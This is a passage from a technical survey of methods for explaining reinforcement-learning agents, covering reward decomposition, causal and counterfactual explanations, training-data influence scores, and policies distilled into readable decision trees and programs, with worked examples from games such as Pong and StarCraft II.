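Milani and colleagues point out that the person designing the explanation splits the reward before the agent starts learning. The choice of split can change the explanation. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot had combined collisions and lateness into one part called "journey". The footbridge's advantage of 6 and disadvantage of 7 would become a single disadvantage of 1. The minimal explanation would then be that lower fines outweigh the extra battery use. The Q-values and the robot's choice would be the same, but the explanation would omit the risk of a collision, the robot's largest reason for taking the bridge.

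Juozapaitis and colleagues reply that many rewards already come as a sum of meaningful parts. The reward for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 had more than ten parts, including kills, deaths and net worth. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) makes the same point about rewards in general, and lists reward decomposition first among methods for explaining agents in wireless networks. Splitting by time avoids the problem because nobody has to name the steps.

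A language model can also split the reward into parts. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in four connected tanks at the right levels. GPT-4.1 rewrites the code for the agent's reward to return each part separately, and a second copy of the model checks the result. Without retraining the agent, the system then simulates its future and reports how much of each part arrives at each step, which combines the split by part with the split by time. The system chose the right explanation tool for 96.7% of users' questions, but this figure measures whether it interpreted the questions correctly, not whether it split the reward sensibly. The language model now chooses the parts instead of the designer, and although a program can check that they add up to the old reward, it can't check that they are the parts a user would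 care about.

### When the expectations are wrong

A learned value can be badly mistaken, and an explanation built on it will then predict things that don't happen. Yau and colleagues treat this as a strength, because the false prediction can show someone debugging the agent why it acted as it did. They trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past games. The second agent stopped taking cards too early. Simulating its future play would show what was likely to happen if it took another card, but not why it declined one. Its *belief map*, a record of the future states that went into its Q-values, showed that it greatly overestimated its chances of going over 21.

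The agent builds the map during training. Whenever it updates a Q-value, it makes the matching update to a table of how often it expects to take each action in each later state, with later visits discounted. For the grid robot's move up, the finished map has 1 for that move, 0.9 and 0.81 for the two moves along the top row, and 0.729 for the move down onto the charger. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove that this sum always equals the Q-value if the Q-table and the map both start at zero. The proof doesn't apply to neural networks, which start from random weights, but Yau and colleagues report that the maps remained informative there.

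They also prove that nobody can recover such a map from the Q-values afterwards. If two routes both lead to a reward of 2, the value of the starting state is 2 whichever route the agent expects to take. Ruggeri and colleagues can still explain a finished policy because they collect new experience and learn from it what the policy's actions lead to. Their forecasts show what the policy will lead to, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect.

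Those forecasts can be wrong as well. For the taxi, Ruggeri and colleagues could compute the true probabilities, and the mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, so a typical forecast was off by less than about 0.03. But the largest errors, depending on the event, were between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the taxi chose and between 0.21 and 0.78 for actions it didn't choose. Any answer to "why this rather than that?" relies on forecasts for an action the taxi didn't choose. Ruggeri and colleagues have yet to try the method on problems with continuous states or actions.

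An accurate forecast may include outcomes that are not among the agent's reasons for acting. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, a robot surgeon may operate knowing that the patient could die. Even if the patient were guaranteed to die without surgery too, withholding surgery would not be as good as operating, so the robot did not intend the death. Yau and colleagues call the contents of a belief map "intended outcomes", but the map covers every state the agent expects to reach, including side effects.

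### Agents that choose without consulting a value

A Q-learning agent compares the Q-values of its actions and takes the action with the highest one. If it has learned the Q-values in parts, comparing them part by part is the calculation that decided the action, but this doesn't explain how the network computed each part. Yau and colleagues say they don't try to understand those internal computations.

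Many deep agents are *actor-critic* agents, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates values. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training, but the actor doesn't use them when it acts, and it may choose an action with a lower estimated value than another. Splitting the critic's estimate into parts can therefore help explain why training favored an action, but not how the actor chose it. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) adds such a split to a broad class of actor-critic methods, mainly to help designers find out why learning has failed.

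Robots may learn split values for reasons unrelated to explanation. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, learns a separate Q-value for each term of the reward, and each Q-value depends only on the parts of the action that affect that term. A reward for reaching a place, for example, depends on how the robot moves its base. This keeps the estimates from picking up accidental correlations and makes them easier to learn. The same values could also explain an action one reward term at a time, though SLAC uses them only for learning.

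Some agents learn a policy directly from rewards and have no value function to split. Their policies still have Q-values, the average return that follows each action, even if the agent never computes them. Kim and colleagues estimate these values by simulation, and Ruggeri and colleagues learn them from experience. Both methods treat the policy as a black box, so they would give the same forecast for two agents that behave identically, even if one had learned to predict the future and the other had only learned which action to take in each state.

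## Explaining by causes and contrasts

On the causal view, an explanation should cite what made the difference between what happened and a relevant alternative. A forecast of an action's consequences doesn't show which part of the situation led the agent to choose that action. In the robot's case, the pit led it to choose up over right, and a researcher can check this by filling in the pit, retraining the robot and watching which way it goes. If the explanation is true, people also know what to change to make the robot act differently.

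Tests like this can separate causes from correlations. Conditional Shapley values gave half the credit for the self-driving car's turn to a distance that its policy ignored. Changing only the distance on the sign would show that the distance had no effect on the turn.

An agent may take one action rather than another because of something in its environment, the state it observed, its policy or its training data, and researchers have built methods for each kind of cause.

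### A causal graph of StarCraft II

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) starts from a *structural causal model*, a set of variables that each have an equation for computing their value from the variables that directly affect them. In a diagram of the model, arrows run from causes to effects. To find out what would have happened in a different case, a program sets one variable to a new value and recomputes everything downstream.

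Their *action influence model* adds the agent's actions. Each arrow belongs to an action, and a variable has a separate equation for every action that affects it. The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, raise an army and attack each other. The graph has four actions (build a supply depot, build barracks, train a unit, attack) and nine variables, among them the numbers of workers, depots, barracks and units. The number of units depends on depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains a unit:

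units = F(depots, barracks), if the action is "train a unit"

A person draws the arrows, and a program learns the equations from the agent's experience during training. Each stored experience updates only the equations for the action the agent took. Linear regression was accurate enough in most of the games the researchers tried.

To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the arrows from that action to the variables that represent the reward. More depots allow more units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings. A long chain could overwhelm a reader, so the program keeps only the first and last links.

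Answering "Why not build barracks?" requires a second chain. More barracks also lead to more units and then to more destruction, so the goals can't explain why the agent chose a depot instead. In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 units. The program uses the learned equations to estimate the conditions under which building barracks would have been the better choice. The only difference is that the agent would need 3 depots instead of 1. The program answers that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. This wording omits the contrast between 1 and 3 depots, which is the part that answers the question.

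Madumal and colleagues tested the models by using them to predict the agent's next action. For each equation, they compared the predicted next value of its variable with the present value, and they predicted the action with the largest gap. With the best type of regression for each task, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, 86.0% in balancing a pole on a cart (a task with two actions) and 72.1% in a simulated moon landing. They were right only 56.9% of the time for a walking robot, whose continuous actions the model can't handle accurately. The prediction rule assumes that the agent tries to follow the best policy and so takes the action with the largest effect. A correct prediction therefore supports the equations and this assumption together.

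The explanations depend on the same assumption. The program produces them from the graph, the state and the action, without examining the policy. If a second agent built a depot in the same state out of a habit that had nothing to do with training units, the program would give the same explanation. The graph's arrows come from a person's knowledge of the game, although *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, describes the models as capturing causal relationships in the agent's knowledge about the world. Madumal and colleagues concede that needing the arrows in advance is a weakness.

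### Learning the graph from data

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) describes a program that finds the arrows in a causal graph. The program draws an arrow from one variable to another if the first variable's current value helps to predict the second's next value, even when all the other current values are known. Neural networks then learn how much each arrow matters under each action, and the program drops the weak arrows. To explain an action, it simulates the most likely next few steps and traces every path from the current state to a reward.

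In a StarCraft II task where the agent earns a point for each marine it trains, the program found that barracks require a depot and that the number of depots limits the number of marines. Those two facts explain why the agent builds depots. In an artificial environment full of misleading correlations, the program recovered 99.3% of the true causal dependencies, compared with 97.0% for learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% for using the networks without the independence tests. In the StarCraft task, the networks alone produced false causal links, such as one from the passage of time to an increase in depots.

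These percentages measure how well the graph matches the environment, not how faithfully it represents the agent. The graph for the marine task had no arrow from workers to money, although workers bring in money. Yu and colleagues attribute this gap to the agent having rarely tried building more workers. The agent also trained partly on experience simulated by the same model, so the missing arrow may reflect what the agent had a chance to learn, even though it misrepresents the game. This is the main advantage of using one model both to train an agent and to explain it. In their tests, agents trained this way performed almost as well as those trained with models that had no readable structure.

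That advantage disappears when the model is learned after the policy has been trained. For a moon lander that was already trained, the program found no causes for the lander coming to rest. Yu and colleagues infer that resting was not an important factor in the policy. But they also say that the policy gave too few opportunities to find out what causes it. With too little data, the program would miss the causes whatever the policy had learned.

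People still choose the variables that the arrows connect. The StarCraft interface supplies hundreds of variables, too many for the independence tests, so the researchers reduced them to six. They say the method's weakness is that it needs variables chosen in advance.

Zhang, Mueller and Papenhausen take a similar approach in *CausalXRL* (2026), which they apply to MicroRTS, a small strategy game. Their system first converts the game state into readable quantities, such as the number of workers. For every pair of quantities, a statistical model made of many decision trees estimates how changing one would affect the other with the rest held fixed. The system draws one graph for the agent's overall behavior and others for particular states, because different strategic situations can have different causal structures. A user can then ask, for example, what would happen to the enemy's heavy units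 if the agent had more barracks.

Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity by checking how well the system predicts the agent's behavior. It was about as accurate as earlier methods on pole balancing and moon landing, and considerably more accurate in MicroRTS and a two-player version of Pong. It also learned its graphs faster than methods based on independence tests, particularly in the complex games. Accurate prediction does not establish that the arrows are causal. Holding the other quantities fixed removes only recorded influences. For example, if the opponent's plan affects both the number of barracks and the number of heavy units, but no variable represents that plan, the graph may show an arrow between the two numbers even though neither affects the other.

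### The smallest change to the state

A *counterfactual state* is a state similar to the actual one in which the agent would have acted differently. The idea comes from work on classifiers, where the standard example is a rejected loan application that the bank would have approved if the applicant's income had been $500 higher. A search for such a state looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the decision. The search needs no causal graph, and it queries the policy directly, so the explanation can't attribute to the agent a preference that the policy lacks.

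The size of the change is not enough, however. The grid robot goes up from the bottom left corner. Adding one to its row puts it in the top left corner, where it goes right. Adding one to its column is an equally small change, but it puts the robot in the pit, where there is no action to choose.

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, therefore include methods that consider only states the agent can reach. Their software library contains three versions of a method called RACCER, which searches for a counterfactual state that is

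- few actions away from the original state,
- at the end of a path that the agent's own policy would be likely to take, and
- likely to come about even if the environment is partly random.

One version of RACCER searches a tree of possible action sequences. RACCER-Advance uses an evolutionary algorithm to search forward from the current state for what could still change the agent's decision. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for a different past that would have led to a different decision now. Preferring likely paths keeps the examples representative of the agent, but it may make the search miss rare situations in which the agent would act badly.

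The fourth method in the library, GANterfactual-RL, learns from recorded states without needing access to the environment. The states are grouped by the action the agent took in them. One network learns to turn a state from one group into a state that could belong to another, while a second learns to tell real states from generated ones.

Gajcin and colleagues compared the four methods on a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations. The agent decides how many bikes to move between which stations. It observes 38 features, including the weather and the number of bikes at each station. They chose 100 states in which the best action was much better than the worst. Each method found a counterfactual for 99% of these states.

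| Method | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 1 millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL also needed around 16 hours of training beforehand. A state counted as plausible if, for example, no station held more bikes than it had room for. All the states from the RACCER methods were plausible because they came from the simulator. But even the tree search, which made the fewest changes, altered 31% of the features, or about 12 of the 38. Someone who sees 12 differences still doesn't know which of them changed the decision. Gajcin and colleagues have not yet tested whether the explanations are useful to people.

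*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) takes the action a user thinks the agent should have taken and shows what the world should have looked like for the agent to take it. The agent, DreamerV3, learns a transition model of its environment, or *world model*. The researchers add a *reverse world model*, which predicts the previous state from a state and the action that led to it, and shows the prediction as an image. This is useful to a user who can rearrange the agent's surroundings but can't retrain the agent. However, the agent would not always choose an action in a state from which that action leads to the given result, so checking the explanation requires running the policy on the generated state.

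### The smallest change to the policy

A counterfactual can also concern performance. Deshmukh, Srivatsan R. and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, ask for the smallest change to a policy that would raise or lower its return to a chosen level. Their method, COUNTERPOL, looks for the policy π that minimizes

|J(π) − R_target| + k · D(π₀ ‖ π)

Here J(π) is the policy's expected return, R_target is the return the user asks for and π₀ is the original policy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities of the two policies, averaged over the states the new policy visits. The constant k sets how much staying close to the original policy counts relative to reaching the target return.

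In one example, a moon lander with an average return of 50 started slowly, dropped fast halfway down and landed near the right-hand flag of its landing zone. With a target return of 100, the new policy descended evenly and landed a little further left, between the flags. With a target of 0, it started fast, went into free fall and landed outside the flags. A walking robot that half knelt on its right leg walked upright when the target was higher, and knelt more and dragged itself along when it was lower. The method produces only the policies, and researchers described the differences by comparing pictures of the policies in action.

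COUNTERPOL came close to the requested return in nearly every test, but the change it made to the policy may not have been the smallest possible. The penalty for leaving π₀ tended to stop the search before it reached the target, so Deshmukh and colleagues replace π₀ with the current policy after every few updates (ten in most tasks). After the first replacement, the formula no longer includes the original policy, and a series of short steps may not follow the shortest route. On the pole-balancing task, lowering the return of one policy from 368 to 250 took an average of 1,340 replacements, while lowering it from 368 to 50 took only 108. If both searches had taken direct routes, the nearer target would probably have needed fewer.

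The team also proves that if the target is the highest possible return, COUNTERPOL is equivalent to *trust-region* training, a standard set of methods that improve a policy while limiting how much each update can change it. In that case, the counterfactual policy is the one the agent would reach with more such training. It shows what a better agent would do differently but doesn't explain why the current agent fell short.

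### Causes in the training data

An agent may fall short because of the experience it learned from. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to trace an agent's behavior to individual training records. They study proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, the current policy acts for a while, and training then updates it on records of what happened. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and an estimate of the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state.

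Records are harder to score in reinforcement learning than in ordinary machine learning, where the training set is fixed. Training on a record changes the policy, which then collects different records. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring a record's effect only within its own round.

They first choose a target, f. To explain an action, f is the logarithm of its probability in the state in question. To explain performance, f is a stand-in for the return, which rises when the policy makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The *gradient* of f lists how fast f would change with each of the network's weights. A second gradient does the same for the record's contribution to the training objective, which is the training loss with its sign reversed. The record's score is the inner product of the two gradients, added up over the updates in the round that use the record:

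score = Σ ⟨∇f, ∇L⟩

The inner product of two gradients is the sum of their products, weight by weight. Suppose a network has two weights and the gradient of f is (2, −1). A record with gradient (1, 1) scores 2 − 1 = 1, so it pushed the policy towards the target. A record with gradient (−1, 1) scores −2 − 1 = −3, so it pushed the policy away.

The most harmful records had badly wrong advantage estimates. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, some poor moves had high positive estimates and some good moves had negative ones. The researchers confirmed these errors by simulating many continuations from the same states and averaging the results.

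They also followed a simulated car as it learned to slow down when close behind another vehicle. Early on, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of traffic. Later, they were records of similar situations, with a vehicle just ahead. Near the end of training, the influence scores were close to zero and mostly noise. The question of why the car slows down could therefore get three different answers, depending on which training round the researcher examines.

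When Hu and colleagues removed harmful records during training, agents needed 20–67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO. Removing the same share at random left agents worse than ordinary training did. The method also worked when they trained a language model to produce less toxic text, and *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) likewise filters the data for training language models. These gains are good evidence that the scores separate helpful records from harmful ones in aggregate, but weaker evidence about any single record. Hu and colleagues concede that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, so a score of −3 does not mean that removing the record would have improved the agent by a definite amount.

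Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) supply the missing definition in *RL-IF*, a follow-up that shares four authors with the earlier paper. A record's influence is the difference between the target after the actual training and after training without that record, counting the effect of any changes in the data the agent would then have collected. Repeating the training for every record would take too much computation, so they estimate the difference by calculating how a small change would carry through the later updates.

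A record's score can reverse when its effect is measured over more rounds. In the moon-landing task, some records that steadied the lander looked harmful within their own round but proved beneficial over later ones. Single-round scores also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode.

To test their scores, Liu and colleagues removed groups of records, retrained the agent over two rounds and checked how well the scores predicted the ranking of the effects. The new scores have a clear meaning but are still weak predictors. For two simulated walking robots, their correlations with the actual ranking were 0.19 and 0.22, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for the method that Hu and colleagues adapted.

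### When several answers are equally good

These methods differ in how they obtain the foil, the alternative action to compare with the agent's. Madumal and colleagues' participants chose an action from a menu, which is practical when the agent has only four actions. The bike-sharing agent has 250, one for each combination of source, destination and number of bikes, so Gajcin and colleagues accepted any state in which the agent would act differently. By that standard, a state in which the agent moves six bikes instead of five counts as an explanation of why it moved five, even if the user wanted to know why it didn't take them from another station.

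Even when the foil is fixed, there may be more than one smallest change that produces it. Suppose a car turns right only if the sign shows both a right arrow and 10 miles. Changing either one is enough to stop the turn, so two counterfactual states are equally close to the original. A user who sees only the one with a different arrow could conclude that the distance doesn't matter. In the bike-sharing tests, all four methods returned a single counterfactual for each state. COUNTERPOL has the same problem with policies. As Rachum and colleagues point out, several policies may be equally close to the original, and which one the search finds can depend on where it starts.

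A training record's influence can also be hard to detect when another record is nearly identical, since removing only one of them may change little. Hu and colleagues found that removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them, probably because the influences of separate records do not simply add up.

A system could show every minimal change, but the user would then have to choose from what may be a long list. To pick one itself, the system needs a rule, such as preferring the state that takes the fewest actions to reach. For the car, that rule would favor whichever sign was closer, even though the arrow and the distance were equally necessary for the turn.

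## Policies that people can read

Advocates of readable policies want agents to run on short decision trees or programs, so that people can learn why an agent acted without probing it from outside. For example, a car might run on the rule "if the arrow points right and the distance is 10, turn right." Reading the rule shows both conditions for the turn, while finding the smallest change to the road sign that stops the turn may reveal only one.

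Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for readable models in general. An explanation added to an opaque model can't match it everywhere, because one that did would compute the same thing and could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which.

A copy that closely matches a model's predictions may still rely on different inputs. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again usually rely on age and criminal record, which correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with. A copy could therefore make much the same predictions from race. The news organization ProPublica fitted such a copy to COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that the copy's use of race doesn't show that COMPAS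 uses it.

Rudin rejects the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least when the inputs are already meaningful. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from reading the models and correcting the data.

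These models make one prediction at a time, but an agent's mistake also changes the states it sees next. A readable policy that is almost right can therefore still fail badly.

### Copying a network into a tree

A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in an action. One tree for the grid robot reads, "Is the robot in the bottom row? If so, go up. If not, is it in the right-hand column? If so, go down. Otherwise, go right." It has five *nodes*, two for the questions and three for the actions, and it matches the robot's policy on every square. The pit doesn't appear in the tree, so a reader has to know the grid to see why the robot avoids going right at the start.

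Trees are hard to train by trial and error, because a small change to an early question can send many states down a different branch. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a network first and then fit a tree to its choices. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Let the network play, and record each state with the action the network took.
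2. Draw a sample from the records, favoring states where a mistake could be costly, and fit a tree to it.
3. Let the tree play, and record the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the old ones and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Step 3 comes from an earlier algorithm, DAgger. The grid shows why it matters. The earlier rule "in the bottom row go up, in the top row go right" fails only in the top right corner, where the robot gets stuck. The network passes through that corner once per run, so its runs produce few records of it. A tree that gets stuck there adds a record labeled "down" with every move, which makes the next tree much more likely to get the corner right.

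For step 2, VIPER weights each state by the difference between its value and the Q-value of the worst action:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

In the middle of the top row, the robot's value is 9 and the worst move leads into the pit, so the weight is 9 − (−10) = 19. In the top right corner, the worst move only wastes time, so the weight is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. These weights are calculated as if the network takes over after one wrong move, so they understate the danger of a corner where the tree would repeat its mistake. The extra records from step 3 partly make up for this.

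| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three trees have the highest possible return. The weights also make the trees smaller. Without the weights, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong.

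### Proving that a tree is safe

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because a computer can check them. In toy Pong, the player only has to keep a ball from getting past a paddle. Both the tree and the ball's motion follow linear rules within each region of the state space. The claim that the tree never misses the ball can therefore be written as linear inequalities, which a standard solver can check for infinitely many states at once.

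The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network didn't fail from that position, but the researchers couldn't rule out other failures. They found a clearly bad move by the tree there and added a question at the top of the tree to prevent it. The solver then proved that the new tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and has at least a minimum vertical speed. Each check took under five seconds.

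The other guarantees cover less. The proof that the pole stays up applies only to the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. For Atari Pong, the researchers had no model of how the game works, so they computed how far the inputs could change before the tree's action changed. This took under three seconds for each of five states. A tool for checking neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

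### Policies as programs

The trees in VIPER's Pong experiments compare one feature at a time with a fixed number. A program can also do arithmetic and use past observations. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs that drive a simulated racing car. A person first writes a *sketch*, a template that limits which programs the search may consider. The racing sketch allowed "if" statements that choose between controllers of a common engineering type, which respond to the current error, the sum of recent errors and the rate of change.

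The search begins with a program that roughly imitates a trained network. It then tries programs with a similar structure, tunes their numerical parameters and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's. As in DAgger, the comparison includes situations that the program itself gets into. The search stops when the return no longer improves.

One resulting program for acceleration uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the center line and 0.40 otherwise. The rest of the program is three constants that set how strongly it corrects an error.

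The programs were slower than the network, by 13% on one track (61.6 seconds per lap against 54.3) and by 45% on a harder one. But on four tracks that neither had trained on, the programs finished every race and the network crashed in every race. The programs also steered much more smoothly. Verma and colleagues credit the constraints in the sketch for this, and without a sketch, their search found no program in 12 hours that could complete a lap. Some of the programs' skill therefore came from the person who wrote the sketch and already knew what a good controller looks like.

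A language model can now supply such knowledge. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one to write policies for multiplayer games as code, instead of training a neural network as earlier methods did.

### Replacing the network or describing it

A decision tree that imitates a network can replace it as the agent's policy, or it can describe the network while the network keeps acting. Rudin's objection applies only to the second use. When the tree is the policy, its mistakes may lower the return, but it still describes the agent's choices correctly.

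The copy that matches a network's choices most often may not perform best. *ReShap* (2026) compares copies of a network trained on the moon-landing task. A decision tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's return. Logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the features, agreed in 73% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's return.

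SYMPOL, the method introduced in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024), trains a decision tree directly with the PPO algorithm instead of copying an existing policy into a tree. The results of a tree's yes-or-no tests change abruptly, which gives PPO no gradient to follow. SYMPOL therefore uses the exact results when the tree acts, but calculates the training updates as if each result changed smoothly. A neural network estimates values during training, but the finished tree acts without it.

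| Task | SYMPOL tree | Copied tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Moon landing | −57 | −150 | 241 |

SYMPOL, which trains trees directly, produced trees with about 50 nodes on average, compared with about 292 for trees copied from a network. Direct training clearly improved results on the pendulum and moon-landing tasks, but even the better tree scored far below the network on moon landing. Marton and colleagues think trees are better suited to environments made of distinct categories than to those governed by physics. In one grid world with lava, SYMPOL's tree scored 0.95 and the network 0.76.

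Reading one of these trees also exposed a flaw in what an agent had learned. In another grid world, the agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the same corner. It succeeded consistently, but its tree showed that it had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, not to look for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents with unreadable policies. They retrained it with the goal and lava in random positions, and with its new tree the agent recognized the goal and solved the task.

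### The wrong paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a similar fault that had gone unnoticed in Pong, one of the most familiar tests in the field. They used agents called SCoBots, which choose actions using only named concepts. One stage lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as the ball's position. The next computes relations between them, such as the vertical distance from the ball to the player's paddle. A small network learns to choose actions from these values, and VIPER then turns the network into a tree. The stages are called *concept bottlenecks* because all the information has to pass through them.

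The researchers followed the branch of the tree that the agent used in one Pong position. The branch depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. They then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay, and that the heights of that paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable guide to the ball's position than the ball itself.

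To test this, they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary deep agents that learn from the screen image fell to the level of random play, which in normal Pong is about −21 on a scale from −21 to 21. Saliency maps had not revealed this problem, because they marked the ball and both paddles as important, which suggested that the deep agents were playing sensibly.

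The agents had also never seen an invisible opponent in training, which could hurt their play whatever they relied on. Delfosse and colleagues therefore used a second test, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They report that both tests cast doubt on the maps.

The correction was simple because the opponent's paddle was a named object. The researchers removed the paddle from the list and trained new agents, which averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the agents that could see the opponent and 16.4 for ordinary deep agents. These differences are smaller than the variation in the scores, so the correction did not measurably reduce performance. The new agents could also play against the invisible opponent. They couldn't aim away from a paddle they didn't observe, but they learned steep shots that are difficult to return.

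The tree gave the researchers a specific suspicion about the deep agents but didn't prove it, because those agents were separate networks. The researchers confirmed it by changing the game. They also had to notice that relying on the opponent's paddle was odd, which is easier in Pong than in a task people understand less well.

### How large a tree can people read?

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, point out that studies with people are expensive and that researchers have no agreed measure of readability. The user studies they cite found that people understand decision trees more easily than equations, and that a model's size affects how readable people find it. They don't name a size at which a tree stops being readable. Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can handle seven things at once,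 give or take two.

A policy is *simulatable* if a person can work through it by hand. This can mean working out one action or reading the whole policy, which is much harder for a large tree. VIPER's Pong tree has 769 nodes, of which 385 are actions. If the tree were balanced, a person could find any action by answering at most nine questions. The half-cheetah tree is almost 13 times as large but, if balanced, would need at most 13 questions. Looking up one decision is feasible in either tree, but nobody is likely to keep 385 branches in mind, let alone 4,879. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is stricter, arguing that people can't simulate deep VIPER trees, although a computer can always list the rules behind an action.

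Kohler and colleagues use two measures to estimate how much effort a person needs to read a policy. They rewrite each policy as plain Python with every calculation spelled out, then measure how long a computer takes to choose an action and how many bytes the code takes up. They did this for policies drawn from about 40,000 small copies of trained networks. Trees were more readable than networks by running time, but a small network could score better on code size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The rankings broadly agree with the user studies, but neither measure shows whether a person would understand the code.

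On these measures, more readable policies didn't always get lower returns. Only the more readable policies solved Pong, perhaps because simpler policies generalize better. The best compromise between readability and return was a tree for Pong and a small network for the moon landing. Other researchers do find that readability reduces performance. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) proves that allowing deeper programs gives stronger policies, but limits its programs to a depth of four because large ones are hard to understand.

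### The inputs matter as much as the rules

The length of a policy depends on what its inputs describe. Suppose a Pong agent should move up whenever the ball is higher than its paddle, and each can be at any of eight heights. A tree that compares one height at a time with a fixed number needs at least 14 questions to express this rule. The tree needs only one question if the difference between the heights is itself an input.

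Delfosse and colleagues saw this effect when they removed the relations between objects from their agents' inputs. The trees did worse in six of nine games, while small networks got noticeably worse in only one, since a network can compute the relations itself.

All the readable policies above start from meaningful inputs. VIPER's Pong tree received the ball's position and speed instead of pixels, and Verma and colleagues' programs used sensor readings. Delfosse and colleagues extracted the objects in each frame from the game's memory, with almost no errors. When they simulated a less reliable detector, which missed 5% of objects and slightly misplaced the rest, the network versions of their agents still learned well in every game but one. With real camera images, however, the detector would probably be a neural network, and the policy would be readable only from the detector's output onwards.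 A list of objects also omits some important information, such as the layout of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

### Skills that may have no short description

Most possible policies have no short description. With four actions and 1,000 states, there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰². If a program can use 100 different symbols, there are only about 10²⁰⁰ programs of 100 symbols, which is far too few. But good policies work because their environments have regularities, and a short rule can sometimes capture these.

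In Seaquest, a submarine game, none of the small policies that Kohler and colleagues tested reached the required 2,000 points. The inputs were 180 numbers describing the objects on the screen, and the largest trees could have 256 leaves. Delfosse and colleagues' agents averaged 1,055 points in the same game, but 2,411 after a person removed concepts that seemed unimportant. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the second result suggests that the choice of concepts may have contributed to the small policies' low scores.

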